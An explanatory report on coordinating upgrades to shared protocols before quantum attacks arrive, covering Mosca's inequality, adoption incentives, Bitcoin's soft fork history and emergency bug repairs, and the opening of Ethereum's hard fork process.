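# Upgrading Shared Protocols Before an Expected Attack Capability Arrives: Bitcoin, Ethereum, the NIST Migration and AI

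## Who must agree before a shared protocol changes, and when they must start

A shared protocol is a set of rules that many separately owned computers follow so that they can work together. Examples include the encryption that protects web traffic and the payment networks Bitcoin and Ethereum. Replacing a weak part of such a protocol takes years because no owner can replace it for the others, so the work sometimes has to start before the danger exists. Researchers may know that attackers will one day gain a new ability, called a *capability jump*, without knowing when. The *lead time* is the time between the start of an upgrade and the arrival of the attack it guards against. Defenders learn how long it was only when the attack arrives.

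The longest-running example of an expected attack capability is the quantum computer. A large enough one would break the mathematics behind most digital signatures and most encrypted connections. No such machine exists, but Bitcoin's developers, Ethereum's developers and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have worked on replacements. In December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, so the replacements might also help protect against those weaknesses.

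### Who runs a blockchain, and what a fork is

A blockchain is a ledger of payments, grouped into blocks, with each block linked to the one before it. A *node* is a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger and checks every new block against the rules. In Bitcoin, *miners* add the blocks. They race to solve a numerical puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block and collects new coins. In Ethereum, *validators* add the blocks. They lock up some of the network's currency, ether, as a deposit and vote on each block. A *client* is the program that a node runs to apply the rules. Ethereum has several, written by separate teams. A *wallet* is the program or device that holds an owner's keys and signs payments.

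The people who must agree to change a shared protocol do not work for one another. A bank or a phone maker can send new software to every machine it controls, but a blockchain has no central server to push an update, according to Spark's company glossary entry *Protocol Upgrade*. Each node operator decides whether to install it.

What happens to operators who don't upgrade depends on the kind of change. A *soft fork* only narrows what counts as valid, so old software still accepts blocks made under the new rule. Bitcoin, for example, capped blocks at one megabyte in 2010. If the network cut that cap to half a megabyte, every block that obeyed the new rule would also obey the old one, and an operator running last year's software might never notice. A *hard fork* allows blocks that old software rejects, so everyone must upgrade or end up on a separate chain. If the network instead raised the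 cap to two megabytes, new software would accept a block of one and a half megabytes and old software would reject it. From that block on, the two groups would keep separate ledgers and, in effect, separate currencies.

A soft fork requires less of ordinary node operators, but it still needs the miners. If only a few miners enforced the half-megabyte cap, the rest would keep producing larger blocks, upgraded nodes would reject those blocks, and the chain would split anyway. Both networks therefore plan *activation*, when a network starts enforcing new rules, carefully. Bitcoin's miners signal their readiness in the blocks they produce, while Ethereum's client teams schedule a hard fork for a fixed date.

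A protocol change can allow a safer kind of signature, but after it activates, each owner still has to use a wallet to move their coins to a new key. Some owners cannot do this because they have died or lost their keys.

### What a quantum computer would break

Every Bitcoin or Ethereum user has two numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. To make a payment, the user's wallet combines the payment message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. An ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public key. Both networks rely for this security on *elliptic-curve cryptography*, the mathematics behind most of today's digital signatures and key exchange.

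In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer recover a private key from its public key. A thief could then sign payments that the network cannot tell from the owner's. *Q-day* is the day such a machine can break the public-key cryptography in use. According to *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a coin's risk depends on whether its public key is visible on the blockchain. Many Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the key, a one-way fingerprint, until the owner first spends from them. After that the key stays public, and any coins left at the address are among the *exposed coins*, whose public keys an attacker could work on at leisure.

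Mining is a separate issue, though public discussion often confuses the two. A second quantum method, Grover's algorithm, speeds up the guessing that miners do, but only slightly. Gershteyn and Alber calculate that even a very fast quantum machine would do about a tenth of the work of one modern mining device.

Q-day is a worse problem for secrets than for signatures. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers exchange some public numbers, use them to compute the same temporary key, and encrypt everything else with that key. An eavesdropper can't read the exchange today but can record it, then on Q-day use Shor's algorithm to compute the key from the recorded public numbers and decrypt the rest. Security people call this *harvest now, decrypt later*.

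Signatures and encryption need to be replaced on different schedules. A Bitcoin owner who moves coins to a quantum-safe key the day before Q-day loses nothing, because a forged signature works only if somebody still accepts it. If a hospital waits that long to replace its encryption, attackers will still be able to read whatever they recorded earlier. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that attackers don't even need to intercept encrypted data on a blockchain, because the public chain already stores it. Companies have therefore upgraded encryption first. Chrome, Apple's iMessage, Amazon's cloud service and Cloudflare already ship quantum-resistant key exchange, while quantum-resistant signatures for ordinary websites remain largely undeployed.

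The replacements, called *post-quantum cryptography*, run on ordinary computers and are designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones. Unlike the two blockchains, this migration has one body that writes the rules. NIST began a selection process in 2016 and released three standards in August 2024, according to its *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. But a standard protects equipment only once its owner installs it, and browsers, bank servers, medical devices and door locks have millions of owners. NIST cannot install it for them, just as Bitcoin's developers cannot upgrade a stranger's node, so this report considers the NIST migration alongside the two blockchains.

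### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, warned early that some systems had less time than others. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, wrote that everything needed to migrate before large quantum computers arrived, and that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should migrate sooner still. The inequality that carries his name says how much sooner. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until the attack. If

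x + y > z

then it is already too late.

Suppose a hospital must keep patient files private for 20 years (x), needs 5 years to replace its encryption (y), and Q-day is 15 years away. Then x + y is 25 years, which is longer than the time left. A file sent on the last day of the old system, in year 5, should stay private until year 25, but an attacker who recorded it could read it in year 15. To be on time, the hospital would have had to start ten years ago. Working faster would reduce the damage but not prevent it, because even if the replacement took no time (y = 0), an attacker who recorded a file sent today under the old system could read it five years too early.

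For signatures on payments, x is near zero because a signature is no longer needed once the network has recorded the payment, so only y matters. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, cites an estimate by the research group Chaincode Labs that a Bitcoin migration would take at least two years in an emergency and more realistically about seven. With y at 7 and z at 15, Bitcoin has eight years to spare. Gershteyn and Alber are more optimistic. They expect a migration that starts promptly in 2026 to end between 2029 and 2031, and they conclude that governance, rather than technology, determines the pace. These estimates can be checked against how long Bitcoin's past soft forks and Ethereum's past hard forks took.

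Some signatures must remain trustworthy for years, so their x is greater than zero. A factory controller may use its maker's public key, stored in hardware, for decades to check that software updates are genuine. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for migrating wide-area networks, therefore uses separate calculations for secrets and authentication. For secrets, it adds the remaining life of the data to the migration time and subtracts the years to Q-day. For authentication, it replaces the life of the data with the required life of the identity, trusted key or signed object. The result for authentication can be as bad as the result for secrets.

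Nobody knows z, the number of years until Q-day, so let F(t) be the probability that Q-day arrives within t years. An owner who delays the start by d years is late with probability F(x + y + d).

For the curve itself, Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts how likely a code-breaking quantum computer was. The averaged answers were 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. Each is a span because the experts chose from ranges of likelihood, and the average depends on whether one reads the bottom or the top of each range. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, drew a smooth curve through each pair of points, of the form

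F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β)

with α = 13.18 and β = 1.433 for the higher reading, and α = 17.90 and β = 1.912 for the lower one. For Bitcoin's seven years, the higher reading gives (7/13.18)^1.433 = 0.40, and 1 − exp(−0.40) is 0.33. The lower reading gives 0.15. Applied to three cases and two starting dates, the curves give these chances of being late:

| Case | x | y | Start at once | Start five years later |
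|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank records kept for five years | 5 | 5 | 28–49% | 51–70% |
| Bitcoin signatures | 0 | 7 | 15–33% | 37–58% |
| Signatures in industrial equipment | 0 | 15 | 51–70% | 71–84% |

The 15 years in the last row is a round figure within the range of 10 to 20 years or more that *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) uses for how often owners replace industrial and embedded systems. The last cell is less reliable than the others because it extends the curve beyond the 15 years that the survey figures cover.

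Five years of delay adds between 14 and 25 percentage points in every row. The probabilities themselves are less certain than these differences. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, which covers the previous year's edition of the same survey, put the ten-year probability at 19 to 34 percent. The security consultant Marin Ivezic, in a 2026 review of the 2025 survey, objects that with 26 respondents and a middle answer that runs from 30 to 70 percent, two or three people changing their minds can move the average a good deal. He also notes that the survey asked about an older method, RSA, and that a smaller machine should be able to break elliptic curves, which would make the Bitcoin row too optimistic. Gershteyn and Alber, who combine surveys with a model of hardware progress, estimate a lower risk of about one in six by 2035 and 30 percent by 2040. On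 their figures too, finishing in 2040 instead of 2035 nearly doubles the chance of being late.

### Why moving alone pays so little

In a shared protocol, y depends mostly on other people. Suppose two banks exchange customer records over a link that is safe only when both ends run the new method. Upgrading costs each bank 1, and each loses 3 if the attack comes while the link still uses the old method. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the attack is certain to come.

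| | Bank B upgrades | Bank B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A upgrades** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −4, B: −3 |
| **Bank A waits** | A: −3, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B upgrades, A loses 1 by upgrading and 3 by waiting, so it does better to upgrade. If B waits, it exposes A to a loss of 3 that A can't avoid by upgrading. Upgrading would add a loss of 1, so A does better to wait too. Both upgrading and both waiting are therefore stable, although both banks would rather upgrade together.

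The uncertain date makes this worse. If the attack comes in time to matter only with probability p, the expected loss falls to 3p, and upgrading together beats waiting together only when 3p is more than 1, which means p must be above one third. The survey's ten-year estimate runs from 28 to 49 percent. Two banks could therefore agree on every fact and cost and still disagree about whether even a joint upgrade is worthwhile, because one uses the low end of the experts' ranges and the other uses the high end.

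Real networks behave much as the table shows. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, observes that a new protocol often becomes worth adopting only after many others have moved, so the natural incentive is to wait. One way out is a "flag day" on which everybody switches at once, but this is impractical or impossible with very many parties. The usual alternative is to run old and new side by side. This is less secure, because an attacker can pick the weaker of the two, or force a connection down to it by pretending not to understand the stronger one. Bank A can install the new method and still lose its records if it keeps the old one for Bank B's sake.

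In *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, Biais, Bisière and colleagues model a hard fork as a game among six miners. A block reward is worth nothing to a miner working alone on a chain, a quarter of its full value if two miners work on it, half with three, three quarters with four, and the full value with five or six. The game has one equilibrium in which all six adopt the fork and another in which none do, however much they would like the new rules, because a miner who switches alone earns coins that nobody else recognises. Something similar happened in 2017, when a group of developers and miners agreed in May to double Bitcoin's block size through a hard fork that November. Many developers and mining companies expected the fork to go through, but it never gained enough support.

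The model also allows a lasting split if the new rules make a block worth at least three times as much to two of the six miners and at most three times as much to the others. Biais and colleagues give the example of Bitmain, a manufacturer of mining machines with a patent on a mining speed-up. Bitcoin's main 2017 upgrade restricted the speed-up, and the breakaway chain Bitcoin Cash did not. Splits tend to harden because each side accumulates coins that would lose their value if it went back. In the worst cases, everyone wishes that the split had not happened and nobody can undo it alone. The economist Stephanie Hurder calls this the "brexit section" of the diagram in *Blockchain upgrades as a coordination game*. She compared majority voting with quadratic voting, a method that gives weight to strong preferences, and found that neither rules out such splits.

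Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, argue that the freedom to leave protects members from others who would exploit their dependence on the network, but makes coordination harder. Bitcoin's holders value that protection, and the same freedom is why nobody can give them a deadline.

Regulators can fine banks and hospitals that wait to upgrade. In the table, a fine of 2 for waiting would change A's choice even if B did not upgrade, because upgrading would cost A 4 and waiting would cost 5. Any fine larger than the cost of the upgrade does the same. Robertson, Brooke and colleagues (2025), in *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks*, held a workshop in Amsterdam with people from industry, government and universities and mapped twelve groups of actors in the Dutch migration. They found that regulators had the strongest direct influence, while standards bodies had indirect influence.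 Several responsibilities had no clear owner, and the rewards and penalties then in place were too weak to prompt a widespread move. These findings come from one half-day workshop in one country, which others regard as advanced in the migration.

### Too early and too late

Moving early costs money and reduces performance. The new methods use much more data. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, a page on the network's official site, puts a quantum-safe validator signature at roughly 3,000 bytes, compared with 96 today, and Ethereum combines the votes of hundreds of thousands of validators. A simple swap would slow the network badly, so developers are building a system to compress the signatures before anyone switches. The new methods also have a shorter track record, and an owner who adopts one that later breaks has to migrate twice. Owners can reduce that risk by running an old and a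 new method together, so that an attacker must break both. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) estimates that one such combination cuts the probability of a break twentyfold and adds 2.3 kilobytes to each connection. The twentyfold figure is rough because it depends on guesses about the odds of future mathematical discoveries, but 2.3 kilobytes is very little for most connections.

Waiting can also have value, because in five years engineers will have better algorithms and a better estimate of z, the time until the attack arrives. This is a reasonable argument for delaying the migration of signatures, as long as the remaining time still covers y, the time the migration takes. It is a weak argument for secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Shaw, reviewing earlier work on migration timing, reports that when somebody is recording the traffic, waiting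 loses some of the benefit of migrating instead of preserving it.

The hospital shows why the chance of being late is not enough to decide when to start. Its x + y is 25, and Shaw's curves put its chance of being late at 85 to 92 percent if it starts now and 93 to 96 percent if it starts in five years, both figures well outside the survey's range. Although the difference is small, waiting would add five more years of patient files to the attacker's archive. Shaw proposes pricing each year of delay by multiplying the value of the data that newly flows that year by the share an attacker could record and by the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has stolen it.

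Shaw tried this on four public systems, using values he assumed from their documentation. For the registration records of MOSIP, a national identity platform, which must stay secret for 50 years, a year's delay cost about $800,000 in future quantum losses, compared with $10,000 a year in losses from ordinary attackers. For a demonstration web shop with short-lived data, the quantum threat did not outweigh the ordinary one for any of the seven kinds of data. These sums are shaky, and Shaw discloses that an earlier draft overstated the losses on two items about tenfold. The more useful result is that the value of the data and how fast new data arrives accounted for 73 to 91 percent of the uncertainty in the quantum cost, while the date of Q-day accounted for only 3 to 17 percent. An owner deciding which secrets to protect first would therefore learn more from an inventory of its own data than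 from another forecast of Q-day.

If a blockchain replaces its signatures too late, attackers can steal coins. Its community could respond in part by agreeing on an emergency hard fork to freeze exposed accounts and move them to new keys. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* warns that this would bring disputes over which payments were genuine, and the cost of reversing some of them. People would also have to notice the theft, but a forged signature passes every check that a real one passes, and whoever owns the first machine able to forge signatures has good reason to keep quiet about it. Even if the machine's builders announced it on the first day, a network that had waited for the announcement and then managed Chaincode's two-year emergency migration would leave its exposed coins open to theft for those two years.

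## Bitcoin's soft forks, 2012 to 2021

Chaincode's estimates of two years for an emergency migration and seven for an ordinary one can be compared with Bitcoin's past soft forks. Bitcoin's developers activated several between 2012 and 2021, and changed the procedure more than once because an earlier attempt had gone wrong. In the early days Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, wrote into the software the block number at which a new rule would start. After Nakamoto left, the remaining developers had to find out whether miners would follow them.

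### Counting miners by hand

Changes to Bitcoin usually start as a numbered document called a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP). In January 2012, Gavin Andresen's *BIP 16* proposed *pay-to-script-hash*, or P2SH. Some owners want to protect coins with several keys, for example by requiring signatures from two of three business partners. Before P2SH, the person paying them had to supply the full spending conditions. With P2SH, the payer sends coins to a 20-byte hash of the conditions, and the recipients supply the conditions when they spend the coins.

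Old software checked that the conditions matched the hash, but it did not check that anyone had met them. A dishonest miner could therefore have taken such coins unless more than half of the mining power enforced the full rule. To measure how much of the mining power enforced it, Andresen asked miners who had upgraded to write "/P2SH/" in their blocks. The rule would apply from 15 February if 550 blocks, about 55 percent of the total, carried the mark in the week before 1 February.

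Too few miners supported BIP 16 at first, so its start slipped to 1 March. On 27 February Andresen (2012), in *BIP 16 status update*, reported that support was still under 50 percent and moved the start to 1 April. Some operators were already running a test release with the earlier date and did not update it. Their nodes enforced the rule too soon and stuck at block 170,059, because the next block contained a payment that broke the rule, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Pay to script hash*. After 1 April, miners who had not upgraded kept producing invalid blocks for several months, according to *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* (2022), a list kept by the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

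For the next fork, BIP 34, developers had the software count miners' support. Miners signaled that they were ready by raising the version number in their blocks from 1 to 2. Once 750 of the last 1,000 blocks were version 2, nodes rejected any version 2 block that broke the new rule. Once 950 were, nodes also rejected every version 1 block. The higher threshold left far fewer miners to produce invalid blocks, and BIP 34 activated in March 2013 without trouble.

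### The split of July 2015

In September 2014 the developer Pieter Wuille found that OpenSSL, the software library Bitcoin used to check signatures, read some signatures differently on different computers. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Soft fork activation*, an attacker could have split the network by making a block that was valid on Linux but invalid on Windows. Wuille and a few others privately wrote a soft fork that allowed only one exact format for signatures.

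*BIP 66* (Wuille, 2015), published that January, argued that Bitcoin should not depend on OpenSSL to decide which blocks are valid. This reason was true but less alarming than the bug the proposal also fixed. It was easy to accept because an OpenSSL update had just made some nodes reject the chain. Wuille disclosed the bug only after the whole network enforced the fix.

BIP 66 used the same automatic count as BIP 34. On 4 July 2015 the count reached 950 of 1,000 blocks, and upgraded nodes began to reject version 2 blocks. Six blocks later, a miner who had not upgraded produced one. Developers had expected several such blocks a day and had expected other miners to ignore them, but other miners built five more blocks on top of this one. If 95 percent of miners had been checking blocks, the chance that the other 5 percent would produce the next five was 0.05^5, about one in three million.

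The cause was that miners with roughly half of the network's mining power had installed custom patches that started work on top of a new block without checking it. A miner who waits to receive and check each new block loses between a few seconds and tens of seconds, and Todd (2015) explained on the day that this is a lot of money on thin margins. By raising their version numbers, these miners had signalled that they would enforce BIP 66, but their software did not.

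Merchants judge a payment by its *confirmations*, meaning the block that contains it and the blocks built on top. Old nodes and many lightweight wallets showed the 96 payments in the first invalid block as having six confirmations when they had none. Developers had to contact the operators of mining pools, groups of miners who combine computing power and share the rewards, and the operators reset their software by hand. A second split, of three blocks, followed the next day. Ordinary users lost nothing, since the valid chain later included their payments, but miners lost more than $50,000. On 15 July, lightweight wallet users were still being advised to wait for 30 extra confirmations.

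Andresen had seen the weakness three years earlier, when some miners marked their blocks in support of a rival to P2SH whose code was unfinished. Andresen (2012) told them on a forum that a mark should mean the code was ready. But miners write the mark into blocks themselves, and other nodes can't tell what software produced it.

### How BIP 9 signalling works

The July splits prompted a new procedure. Under the old one, a miner with an out-of-date version number lost the block even if every payment in it obeyed the new rule, which is what happened on 4 July. The old procedure could also handle only one upgrade at a time, and it never expired, so an unpopular proposal would stay pending indefinitely. Wuille, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *BIP 9*, replaced it with these steps:

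1. Each proposal gets one of 29 bits in the block's version field. A miner who is ready for the change sets that bit to 1. Nodes do not reject a block for leaving it at 0.
2. Counting begins at a start time, about a month after the software comes out, so that people running test versions cannot trigger the change.
3. Nodes count in fixed windows of 2,016 blocks, which take about two weeks. If at least 1,916 blocks in one window (95 percent) set the bit, the soft fork locks in. Otherwise the count starts again from zero.
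4. After lock-in, one more window passes before nodes enforce the rule. The remaining miners have those two weeks to upgrade.
5. If the fork has not locked in by the timeout, normally a year after the start, the proposal fails and a later one can reuse its bit.

Three related changes to time-locked payments were the first to go through this procedure, and they activated smoothly in July 2016. Bitcoin Core (2016), the project that maintains the main Bitcoin client, told miners they did not have to upgrade unless a fork locked in.

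BIP 9 still relied on miners' signals without checking that the miners were ready to enforce the new rules. It also let a small minority block a change that everybody else wanted, since 101 blocks without the bit in every window, about 5 percent, were enough to prevent activation. That did not matter while the changes were uncontroversial.

### SegWit and the fight over block size

*Segregated witness*, or SegWit, moves signatures into a separate part of the block that old nodes do not count towards the size limit, so blocks can hold more payments without a hard fork. It also stops third parties from altering a payment's identifier before a miner records it. Its developers published the proposal in December 2015, during an argument over whether to raise the limit itself. Miners could signal support for it from 15 November 2016. That support stalled near 30 percent, according to LearnBitcoin's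 *BIP 148 (UASF)*.

Some users thought that miners were abusing their veto. In March 2017, *BIP 148*, by the pseudonymous developer Shaolin Fry (2017), proposed that users force SegWit's activation. From 1 August, nodes running BIP 148 would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Bitcoin Magazine explained that if enough exchanges and merchants ran such nodes, they would not accept the coins earned by miners who refused to signal. Every surviving block would then carry the signal, so the BIP 9 count would pass 95 percent. Fry chose this indirect method because many nodes would not accept a new SegWit deployment until the first one expired in November.

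BIP 148 was dangerous if only some users adopted it. If most miners had ignored its deadline, those users could have ended up on a small separate chain, accepting payments in coins that nobody else recognised. Bitcoin Core's developers declined to add BIP 148 to their client. In *BIP 148 support* (2017), the public discussion of the code, the developer Alex Morcos objected that there "clearly is not widespread consensus" for it.

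Meanwhile the companies and mining pools behind the May 2017 plan to double the block size, known as the New York Agreement or SegWit2x, had agreed to activate SegWit first. James Hilliard (2017), an engineer at a firm linked to Bitmain, proposed a way to do this in *BIP 91*. If 269 of 336 blocks (80 percent of a little over two days' mining) signalled support, miners would begin to reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. The other 20 percent would then have to signal too or lose their rewards, so 80 percent support would produce the 95 percent that BIP 9 required.

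BIP 91 suited the companies, and it also suited the BIP 148 users because it made blocks signal for SegWit before 1 August. It locked in on 21 July and took effect two days later. SegWit locked in on 9 August and activated on 24 August, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 91*. BitMEX notes that only a tiny minority of users enforced BIP 91, so the risk of a split was higher than usual during those weeks.

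People still dispute why the miners accepted BIP 91. They did so nine days before the BIP 148 deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced them, but many had also signed an agreement that promised larger blocks in return.

On 1 August a group that rejected the compromise and wanted larger blocks without SegWit created a separate chain, Bitcoin Cash, by hard fork. Everyone who held bitcoin at that moment then had the same number of coins on both chains. According to Bitcoin Institute's *The block-size war (2015–2017)*, one backer was Jihan Wu of Bitmain, who had also signed the New York Agreement. After many users and several businesses objected, Mike Belshe, one of the agreement's negotiators, cancelled the agreement's own hard fork on 8 November, about a week before it was due.

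SegWit took 20 months to go from numbered proposal to activation. Developers needed the first 11 months to finish and release the software, and the deadlock over signalling lasted another eight.

### Taproot's short trial

Taproot makes complicated spending conditions look like an ordinary payment on the blockchain, so they cost less and reveal less. It also puts a public key on the blockchain as soon as coins arrive, which some people later objected to in the dispute about quantum computers. Hardly anybody opposed Taproot itself, but after 2017 developers could not agree on how to activate it.

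*BIP 8* (Fry and Dashjr, 2017) defined a version of signalling that could end in compulsory activation. Miners could choose whether to signal until the last window, when nodes would start to reject blocks that did not signal. Supporters wanted to remove the miners' veto. Critics feared that compulsory activation would raise the risk of a chain split or make it look as though developers could dictate the rules.

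Russell O'Connor suggested *Speedy Trial*, a way to postpone the dispute over compulsion. Miners would get about three months to signal, with a threshold of 90 percent instead of 95. The dispute would not need to be settled if they reached the threshold, and a failure would be clear by 11 August 2021.

In the first window, fewer than 28 percent of blocks signalled support. Tran (2021) reported that most pools were still consulting their miners or had technical problems, and that most miners said they would support the upgrade. Enough miners then signalled for Taproot to lock in on 12 June. Under BIP 9 it would have activated two weeks later, but the trial delayed activation to give operators time to prepare, and nodes began enforcing the rules on 14 November.

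In *Bitcoin's Quantum Migration*, the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) says Taproot passed easily partly because it placed no significant burden on any group. SegWit, by contrast, came during a fight over block size and restricted Bitmain's patented speed-up.

### Activation and use

Once a fork activates, owners can use the new feature, but wallets and exchanges still have to add support for it. The table gives the time from the numbered proposal to activation, and measures adoption by the share of transactions that used the feature.

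| Fork | Proposed | Activated | Time taken | Share after one year | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2SH | January 2012 | April 2012 | 3 months | no figure | no figure |
| BIP 66 | January 2015 | July 2015 | 6 months | all | all |
| SegWit | December 2015 | August 2017 | 20 months | about 40% | 62–70% |
| Taproot | January 2020 | November 2021 | 22 months | 1–2% | 15–20% |

The histories by BitMEX and Optech give no usage share for P2SH. Developers discussed Taproot before it had a BIP number, and Ivezic counts about three years from the first discussion to lock-in.

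BIP 66 tightened the format of signatures that everybody already used. Very few payments had broken the new format even before activation, and afterward no block could include one that did, so there was no second stage in which users had to adopt the change. SegWit and Taproot were optional. As CoinDesk's *One Year Later, What's Holding Back SegWit Adoption on Bitcoin?* points out, a soft fork lets people who do not upgrade carry on as before, so businesses put off upgrading.

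On SegWit's first anniversary, CriptoNoticias reported adoption of nearly 40 percent and named Binance and Blockchain.info as large services that had not switched. Other figures from the same period range from CoinDesk's 36 percent to the 53.82 percent that CryptoGlobe (2018) reported for a single day in October. The Block's *Segwit adoption tapers off after rapid early growth* found that adoption had stalled between 40 and 50 percent, probably because the savings did not justify the cost for large exchanges. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from one company, Spark, whose *Bitcoin SegWit & Taproot Adoption Tracker* lists 62 percent in January 2020, more than 70 percent in 2021 and about 87 percent in 2022.

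Taproot's share depends heavily on what one counts. Spark put it above 39 percent in January 2024, when people were using it to attach images and tokens to tiny amounts of bitcoin, before it fell back to 15 to 20 percent. Glassnode, which counts transactions that spend at least one Taproot coin, gave 7.5 percent for 17 May 2026. In July 2025, Murch (2025) counted 58 million unspent Taproot coins in *A Taproot-native (re-)bindable transaction bundle proposal*, more than a third of all unspent coins. A mailing list member who posts as /dev/fd0 pointed out that 86 percent of them held less than 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin), about a dollar at the time.

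Measured by value, Taproot's share was small. James O'Beirne, another developer in the same discussion, cited two estimates for May 2025, 0.1 percent and 0.75 percent. A developer named Antoine replied that Taproot's share of the value in newly created coins had risen from 1.6 to 6.7 percent in a year. He also expected adoption of new features to slow as Bitcoin matures.

SegWit is therefore the better guide to how long a quantum-safe signature might take to spread. It took more than six years from its proposal to reach about 87 percent of transactions, which is close to Chaincode's estimate of seven years. A quantum-safe migration could go faster, because the threat of theft is a stronger motive than lower fees. But the 87 percent figure leaves out coins that never move, and a migration would also have to deal with those.

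### Emergency repairs

Bitcoin's developers have fixed serious bugs in a small fraction of that time. In August 2010 someone exploited an arithmetic error to create 184 billion bitcoin in a transaction that spent half a bitcoin. Developers released a fix about five hours later, and the corrected chain overtook the bad one after roughly 51 blocks.

The next emergency began on 11 March 2013, when a miner produced the largest block up to that date. Version 0.8 of the client accepted it, but older versions rejected it because they used a different database that could not handle so many changes at once. The network split, with about 60 percent of the mining power on the 0.8 side.

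At 23:06 the developers in an online chat channel realised what had happened. Andresen, by then the lead developer, at first objected to abandoning the 0.8 chain, since the majority of mining power is supposed to win in Bitcoin. Luke Dashjr, another developer, answered that old nodes would never accept the 0.8 chain, but 0.8 nodes would accept the old chain once it became longer. Miners therefore had to downgrade, although users saw a warning that they might need to upgrade.

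The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with 20 to 30 percent of all mining power, offered to move the majority back to the old chain single-handedly. The developers had agreed by 23:45, 39 minutes after they recognised the split. BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, downgraded and gave up the rewards they had earned on the losing side. The old chain caught up after nearly eight hours, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50*. One user spent the same $10,000 twice to show that it was possible, then published the details.

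*Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, a reconstruction from the chat log by Princeton's research centre CITP, credits central coordination with ending the split. If there had been thousands of small miners instead of a few pools, each might have waited for the others to downgrade first. Vitalik Buterin, later a founder of Ethereum, thought Bitcoin would have carried on even if the developers had done nothing, and only users of old versions would have been inconvenienced. The Princeton account disputes this, because many miners leave their machines unattended and a split lasting days would have given thieves time to learn how to spend coins twice.

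The 2018 bug was more dangerous, and its repair relied on secrecy. At 14:57 on 17 September an anonymous reporter told several developers of a flaw that could crash nodes. Within three hours the developer Matt Corallo saw that the same flaw would let a miner spend the same coins twice within one transaction and so create bitcoin from nothing. According to Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018), the developers decided to announce only the crash risk. This gave operators a reason to install the patch, which fixed both problems, without revealing to attackers that the flaw could also be used to create bitcoin.

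The developers contacted the Slush pool directly, which was running the fix by 20:48. The patch became public at 21:57, seven hours after the report, and the finished release came out the next evening. On 20 September somebody revealed the flaw's full severity on a forum, and the developers confirmed it. By then they believed that more than half of the mining power had upgraded. Nobody exploited the flaw on the main network. After the disclosure somebody exploited it on the test network, according to Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*, and nodes there that had not upgraded got stuck.

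These repairs went quickly because everyone wanted a single chain and a fixed supply of coins, and the developers only had to work out how to restore them. According to the Princeton account, the dispute over block size had no correct answer of that kind because the parties wanted different things and trusted nobody to choose for them. A repair also needs action from far fewer people. Developers release emergency fixes without signalling, each node is safe as soon as its operator installs the fix, and a few large pools can switch most of the mining power to the fix in an evening. Wallets stay the same and owners do not have to move their coins.

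Ivezic argues that Bitcoin could not respond to a quantum attack as quickly as it has fixed some bugs, because a quantum-safe signature would need signalling, new wallets and action by every owner. Even a bug fix is slower when it needs a new rule across the whole network. BIP 66 was an uncontroversial fix for a security hole, yet it took ten months from Wuille's discovery to enforcement, and during that time the network's safety depended on a few developers keeping quiet. The 2013 repair also took months to finish. Developers limited the size of blocks for two months so that operators of old nodes could upgrade or change a setting, and *BIP 50* (Andresen, 2013) records that a block on 16 August cut off those who had done neither.

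## Ethereum's hard forks, 2016 to 2025

Ethereum activated 18 hard forks between July 2016 and December 2025, counting the entries in Nixo's *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)*. Bitcoin, by comparison, went more than four years between SegWit and Taproot. Ethereum's developers normally agree on when a fork will activate and write that into every client, without waiting for signals from the people who add blocks.

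### How a hard fork gets its date

A change begins as an Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP), which anyone may write. Client developers discuss the proposals on weekly livestreamed video calls. Nixo Rokish leads the protocol support team at the Ethereum Foundation, the Swiss nonprofit that coordinates much of the work. In *Ethereum core governance explained*, Rokish counted an average of 98 people on a call and 567 different people over just under a year. Nobody appoints the participants, and they decide by rough consensus instead of voting.

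The clients must agree exactly. Ethereum runs *smart contracts*, programs stored on the blockchain, and charges for each step of a program in units called *gas*. Tim Beiko (2024), in *AllCoreDevs 2024 Recap & 2025 Outlook*, gives the example of a proposal that changes the gas price of one operation. If one client applied the new price a block before another, the first might find that a transaction had run out of gas while the second completed it, and each would reject the other's blocks. *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, a page on the network's official site, names eleven clients, written by separate teams in six programming languages. This variety keeps the network running if one client crashes, but it also means testing every change in every combination of clients.

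By Rokish's account, a fork now goes through these steps:

1. Developers pick one main feature for the fork, then some smaller ones.
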